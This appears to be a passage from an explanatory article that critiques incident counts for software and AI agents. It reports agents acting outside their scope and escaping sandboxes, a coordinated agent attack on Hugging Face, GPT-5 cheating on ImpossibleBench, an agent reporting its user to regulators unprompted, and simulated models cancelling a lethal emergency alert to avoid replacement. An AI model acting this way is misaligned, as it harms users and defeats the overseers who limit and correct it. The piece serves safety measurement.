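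Some of these categories depend heavily on judgment. Prokop calls one of them, "unknown-unknowns", highly subjective. It is for incidents the developers could not reasonably have foreseen, and the nine incidents in it include Flight 72 and the 737 MAX. Both classifications are debatable, since a Boeing employee had asked about MCAS's single sensor, and Australian investigators thought Airbus could probably have found the gap in its filter.

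An earlier edition, *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (Prokop, 2023), covered 47 incidents and classified 30% as involving missing code. That share rose to 40% of 55 incidents in the later edition, so either all eight additional incidents involved missing code or the teams changed some earlier answers. The share involving wrong output barely changed, from 87% to 85%, so that finding is more robust.

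But the 85% is based on failures that somebody considered worth recording. A computer that freezes for a moment and restarts without consequences rarely gets into NASA's archives or the news, so the figure probably overstates how often failing software produces wrong output. The list is also incomplete, since it omits the friendly aircraft that Patriots shot down in 2003. Its only Patriot entry is from 1991, when a growing rounding error made a battery miss an Iraqi Scud that killed 28 American soldiers.

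### Twenty-two incidents with AI agents

In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), Mohamed Aly Bouke, a researcher at Multimedia University in Malaysia, made a similar audit of AI agents. He looked for events between January 2025 and September 2026 in which an agent had an effect outside its scope or tried to. He counted only events that the developer, an evaluator or a public body had reported first-hand, and found 22.

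In 20 of the 22 cases, the agent had an effect outside its scope. The other two were experiments designed to keep any effect inside the test environment. In 19 cases, agents could reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

Six incidents involved a task that the agent could not complete within its scope. In nine others the reports leave this unclear. Thirteen reports state that the agent continued instead of stopping or asking a human, and five do not mention stopping. The remaining four are more varied:

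- Google's Gemini broke into real systems three times during tests and stopped each time once it recognised that the target was real.
- An Anthropic research model ended its attack on a computer after recognising that the machine had nothing to do with its task.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but the command did not work because the test was misconfigured. It tried to give up seven more times.
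- In a test of Claude 4, an agent reported its user to regulators and the media. Nobody had approved this, so Bouke does not count it as safe stopping.

The Opus 4.6 case is a reason to read the other 13 with caution. Someone who saw only the outcome would have recorded that the agent did not stop, without knowing that the test had given it no working way to do so.

These numbers are less reliable than they look. A second reader of the same reports agreed with the first on whether the task was possible in only 55% of cases, and on stopping in 77%. One of the six tasks counted as "impossible", from Britain's AI Security Institute, did have a solution, but the agent believed it had none. What counts as one incident also varies. One entry covers the attack on Hugging Face by about 700 agents, and another covers a whole set of cases from a METR risk report.

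The count of 20 effects in 22 incidents probably overstates how often agents succeed when they try to leave their scope. People usually write an incident report because something happened, and hardly any of these reports mention attempts that failed.

### Never-solved tasks and the ratio of 47

Bouke notes from OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack that the company's hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board, 93% were among those 198.

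Suppose the agents discussed 100 tasks. They then discussed 93 of the 198 never-solved tasks, or 47%, but only 7 of the other 700, or 1%. The ratio is

(93/198) / (7/700) ≈ 47.

The ratio does not depend on the number of tasks discussed, because that number cancels out. Rounding has little effect, since a true share between 92.5% and 93.5% would give a ratio between 44 and 51.

A more serious weakness is that the ratio compares tasks rather than agents or attempts. An agent that solves its task stops, while one that is stuck keeps running and has more time to find the board. Part of the difference may therefore come from longer exposure rather than a greater inclination to break the rules. If the never-solved tasks had received ten times as many attempts, the ratio per attempt would be closer to five. "Never solved" also includes tasks that are possible but very hard, and discussing a task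 on the board is very different from attacking a company. Bouke assumes, without being able to check, that both of OpenAI's percentages refer to the same 898 tasks.

A link between impossible tasks and rule-breaking is still plausible, because OpenAI named such tasks as one cause of the attack. However, the figure of 47 is not a reliable estimate of how many times an impossible task multiplies the danger.

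### How the chance of escape builds up

Bouke's model separates exposure from inclination. It treats an agent's run as a series of up to *K* attempts. On each attempt, the agent may complete the task as approved, stop safely, or *escape*, meaning it has an effect outside its scope. If none of these happens, it tries again.

The chance of escape on one attempt is

*e* = *a* × *b*,

where *a* is the chance that the agent tries something outside its scope and *b* is the chance that the environment lets it succeed. If an agent tries on 5% of its attempts and a fifth of those tries succeed, *e* is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. Training and instructions mainly reduce *a*, while barriers and restricted passwords mainly reduce *b*. Halving either one halves *e*.

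Let *h* be the chance that an attempt ends the run in any of the three ways. The run is still going after *t* − 1 attempts with probability (1 − *h*)^(*t* − 1), so the chance of escaping on exactly attempt *t* is *e*(1 − *h*)^(*t* − 1). If the chances stay constant, adding these up for *K* attempts gives

*F*(*K*) = (*e*/*h*)[1 − (1 − *h*)^*K*].

Take an agent that has a 0.01 chance of escaping and a 0.01 chance of completing the task on each attempt, and never stops safely. Then *h* = 0.02, and within ten attempts the chance of escape is

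0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰) ≈ 0.091,

which Bouke prints as 0.092. If both chances are 0.10, it is

0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 0.446.

Each agent is as likely to escape as to finish its task, so with unlimited attempts each would escape in half its runs. After ten attempts, however, the second agent has escaped almost five times as often as the first, because its runs end sooner. A low escape rate in a short test may therefore mean only that the test stopped before most runs had ended.

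Safe stopping matters most when there is nothing to complete. Suppose that the task is impossible and *e* is 0.01. An agent that never stops will eventually escape with certainty, however small *e* is. If it also has a 0.04 chance of stopping safely on each attempt, the chance that it ever escapes falls to

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2.

| Attempts allowed | Chance of escape without safe stopping | Chance of escape with safe stopping |
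|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| No limit | 100% | 20% |

The ability to stop makes little difference over ten attempts, but it becomes important in long runs, which developers increasingly want agents to manage.

Many agents can make up for few attempts. If 20 agents run independently and each has a 9.1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.091)²⁰ ≈ 0.85.

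The formula does not apply to agents that share what they find, as those in the Hugging Face attack did, because such agents are not independent.

Real chances are not constant either. An agent that meets a barrier may give up or look for another way round, so *a* depends partly on *b*. Bouke presents the model as a measurement tool, not a theory of why agents escape. So far nobody can apply it fully to a real incident, because no report gives the number of attempts before the successful one. Bouke also audited 102 tests of agent safety, and none recorded everything the model needs. Eighty-seven of the tests recorded actions outside scope or violations of the task's specification, but only 20 of those also recorded safe stopping as a separate outcome.

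### Experiments on stopping, barriers and lost rules

Some of those tests do measure parts of the model. In ImpossibleBench, the checks on a coding task contradict its written specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Bouke reports that GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set of tasks, and on 9% when it could flag a task for a human instead. This is the best evidence here that giving an agent a way to stop reduces rule-breaking, because the tasks were the same in both conditions. It does not show whether GPT-5 stopped when it would otherwise have cheated, or whether having the option made it less inclined to cheat.

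Another study that Bouke cites measured attempts and effects in the same runs. Under one model, agents attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%. In a different test, agents tried a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs (92%) and succeeded in three (12%). The second group looks far safer if only effects are counted, though its agents tried at least as often.

Summer Yue suspected that her email agent lost her instruction when its software summarised older text. *The Missing Boundary*, also in Bouke's audit, describes an experiment on this kind of failure. Agents went outside their limits in 87% of runs when the summary left out the rules on what they were authorised to do. Separately, in ten high-risk settings, restoring the original rule lowered the rate from 62% to zero, although the dangerous tools still worked. Yue's explanation is therefore realistic, but the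 experiment cannot show that this is what happened in her inbox.

### A test built from real cases

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AuthorizationBench, a test of whether agents stay within what their users have authorised. The researchers collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authorisation from news reports, online forums, legal documents and research papers. They turned each case into a task and added 242 variations, for a total of 286 tasks.

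Each task comes with an "authorisation contract" that contains the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the actions that would exceed the user's authority. In one task, the user asks an agent to work out why a program will not compile and to consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but may not post there through the user's account. One agent posted a reply containing sensitive code, then reported the correct fix, so it would have received full marks on a test that scored only the result.

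The simulated environment does not block the forbidden action, so *b* in Bouke's model is close to 1 and the results mostly reflect what the agent chooses to do. It also includes a simulated user, who answers questions and refuses anything outside the authorisation. The researchers ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three different programs for running agents. That made

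286 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 6,864 runs.

| Runs compared | Share with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|
| All runs | 19.2% |
| Best and worst of the 24 combinations | 10.5% and 26.6% |
| Low and high reasoning effort | 19.3% and 19.1% |
| Forbidden action directly harmful, or not | 17.9% and 20.8% |
| Planted malicious instruction, or ordinary pressure | 17.6% and 23.5% |
| Agent asked the user before finishing, or did not | 14.0% and 21.6% |

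More reasoning made no overall difference. The gap between harmful and harmless actions is small enough to be due to chance. Results under malicious instructions and ordinary pressure differed by more than chance would explain, which suggests that protecting agents from attackers would leave much of the problem unsolved.

Agents took fewer unauthorised actions when they asked the user, even after the researchers adjusted for the model, the software, the reasoning effort and the field of work. However, agents may have asked more often on tasks where the boundary was easier to notice. The simulated user was also always available and never approved a forbidden action by mistake, which can't be expected of a busy person answering many questions.

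A language model judged the runs. A human checked 100 of them and agreed with the model's decision about authorisation in 97. The model checked only for the forbidden actions listed in each contract, so it missed any others.

In the test by Zhang and colleagues, agents went beyond what the user had authorised at a rate of 19.2%. Every task was based on a case in which an agent had already gone wrong, and includes some pressure to do so again. Most of an ordinary user's tasks do not. The rate is useful for comparing models and conditions on the same tasks, but it does not support the paper's claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them.

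### The cancelled emergency alert

Anthropic's best-known simulation, from June 2025, is even further from everyday use. According to highlights reprinted in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic tested 16 leading models from several developers in fictional companies, where they could send emails and read sensitive information. It gave the models harmless business goals, then set up situations in which the fictional company was about to replace them or had changed direction in a way that conflicted with their goals.

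In the most extreme version, the executive in charge of shutting down the model was trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen. An automatic alert to the emergency services passed through the model, which had permission to cancel false alarms, and the executive would die if the model cancelled this one.

Most of the models cancelled it, according to Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models. Katie Baker, writing for the technology site EM360Tech, adds that the prompt had clearly forbidden misuse of the cancel function. No real person was in danger.

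LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, concluded that current models have almost no firm limits when their goals or continued existence are at stake. Willison's criticism that the scenario was "particularly contrived" is fair, since Anthropic combined a threat to the model, a dying man responsible for that threat and a single button that would decide the outcome. Companies don't set up their emergency alerts this way. Models can also behave differently when the text suggests a test, so the result might not carry over to a real building.

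The objection rules out using the result to estimate how often an agent would let someone die. It is weaker against the narrower conclusion that, if Baker's account of the prompt is right, most of the models took a lethal action in the simulation despite a written prohibition.

### What the databases contain

Two public databases collect incidents from actual use: the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, which covers AI, algorithms and automation. For *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), Wang, Xiao and colleagues searched the databases' 3,754 records for failures in the interaction between people and agents. They kept 695 incidents and sorted them into 12 kinds, with some incidents belonging to more than one.

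The study found *boundary violations* in 261 incidents, or 38%. It defines these as cases where an agent reached further or did more than the user understood they had delegated. The definition covers OpenAI's Operator, which spent about $31 on a dozen eggs when a journalist had asked it only to find cheap ones. It also covers an image generator that gave an Asian student lighter skin and blue eyes when she wanted a more professional photograph. That result is offensive, but most people wouldn't describe it as an agent exceeding its authority, so a stricter definition would give a lower count.

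Of the 261 boundary violations, 170 came from systems whose users took part at each step and 91 from more autonomous ones, which is 37.5% and 37.6% of all incidents in each group. These similar shares don't show whether autonomous systems violate boundaries more often, because the shares could be the same even if those systems failed ten times as often in every way. Wang and colleagues warn that their counts describe what people reported, not how common each failure is.

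The researchers also checked how much their search had missed. In a sample of 280 of the 2,775 records it had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the study, which implies about 230 in total.

The databases themselves miss more. Among incidents with "agent" in the title, one had 20, the other had 16, and only six were in both. Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate the size of an animal population. If the first database contains six of the second's 16 incidents, it has caught about 37.5% of them. If it catches the same share of all such incidents, its 20 come from a total of about

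20 / 0.375 ≈ 53,

although the two together list only 30. Even 53 is probably too low. Both databases rely on news reports and so tend to record the same well-known events, which makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance. An incident that no journalist hears about is unlikely to reach either of them.

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, avoided relying on journalists by searching the social network X. They collected 3,391,950 posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI together with signs of trouble and included a screenshot or a link to a conversation. Language models narrowed these to 183,420 possible reports and then to 895 that looked credible. Removing duplicates left 698 incidents in which a system seemed to act against its user's wishes or conceal something. Of these, 516 received the lowest qualifying score.

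The count rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while the number of possible reports rose only 1.7-fold. More talk about misbehaving AI therefore does not fully explain the increase, though more use might. Without knowing how many people were running agents each month, it is impossible to tell whether agents became more likely to misbehave or there were just more of them. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the screenshots may be fake.

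### Why none of these counts is an accident rate

A deviation appears in a list of incidents only if someone notices it, considers it important and makes it public, and a researcher then finds the report. Serious deviations are more likely to appear. Suppose agents go outside their scope 1,000 times and cause visible damage in 50 of those cases. If people report 40% of the damaging events and 1% of the harmless ones, the record will contain 20 damaging events and about 10 harmless ones. About two-thirds of the recorded incidents would involve damage, compared with 5% of all the deviations.

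This is *reporting bias*, and it also affects when incidents are disclosed. Seventeen of Bouke's 22 incidents became public between July and September 2026, when the Hugging Face attack drew attention to the subject and developers searched their old records. One of the 17 had happened in October 2025. A graph of incidents by disclosure date would show a sudden rise, much of it because people were looking harder.

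The rules for inclusion also affect which incidents the audit covers. Only one of the 22, the Replit deletion, happened in ordinary use, and the others come from tests, training and experiments. Bouke wanted first-hand reports, and it is large developers that write them. A small business whose agent deletes its customer records is more likely to post about it on X, or not report it at all. The audit therefore cannot show that agents misbehave more in laboratories than in offices.

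A rate also needs a denominator, like the flight hours for Flight 72 or the miles for Waymo's crashes. For AI agents, that would be the number of runs or, better, of attempts. The 698 incidents from X would amount to about one in 14,000 runs if there were ten million runs, or one in 14 million if there were ten billion. Both rates would be minimums, because many users never post about what went wrong.

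A United Nations scientific panel has called for incident reporting like that already used in aviation and medicine. Bouke proposes that each report on an agent state whether the task was possible within scope, whether the agent had a working way to stop and used it, and what allowed the action to succeed. Such reports would make incidents easier to compare, but calculating an incident rate would also require developers to publish how many runs ended without an incident.
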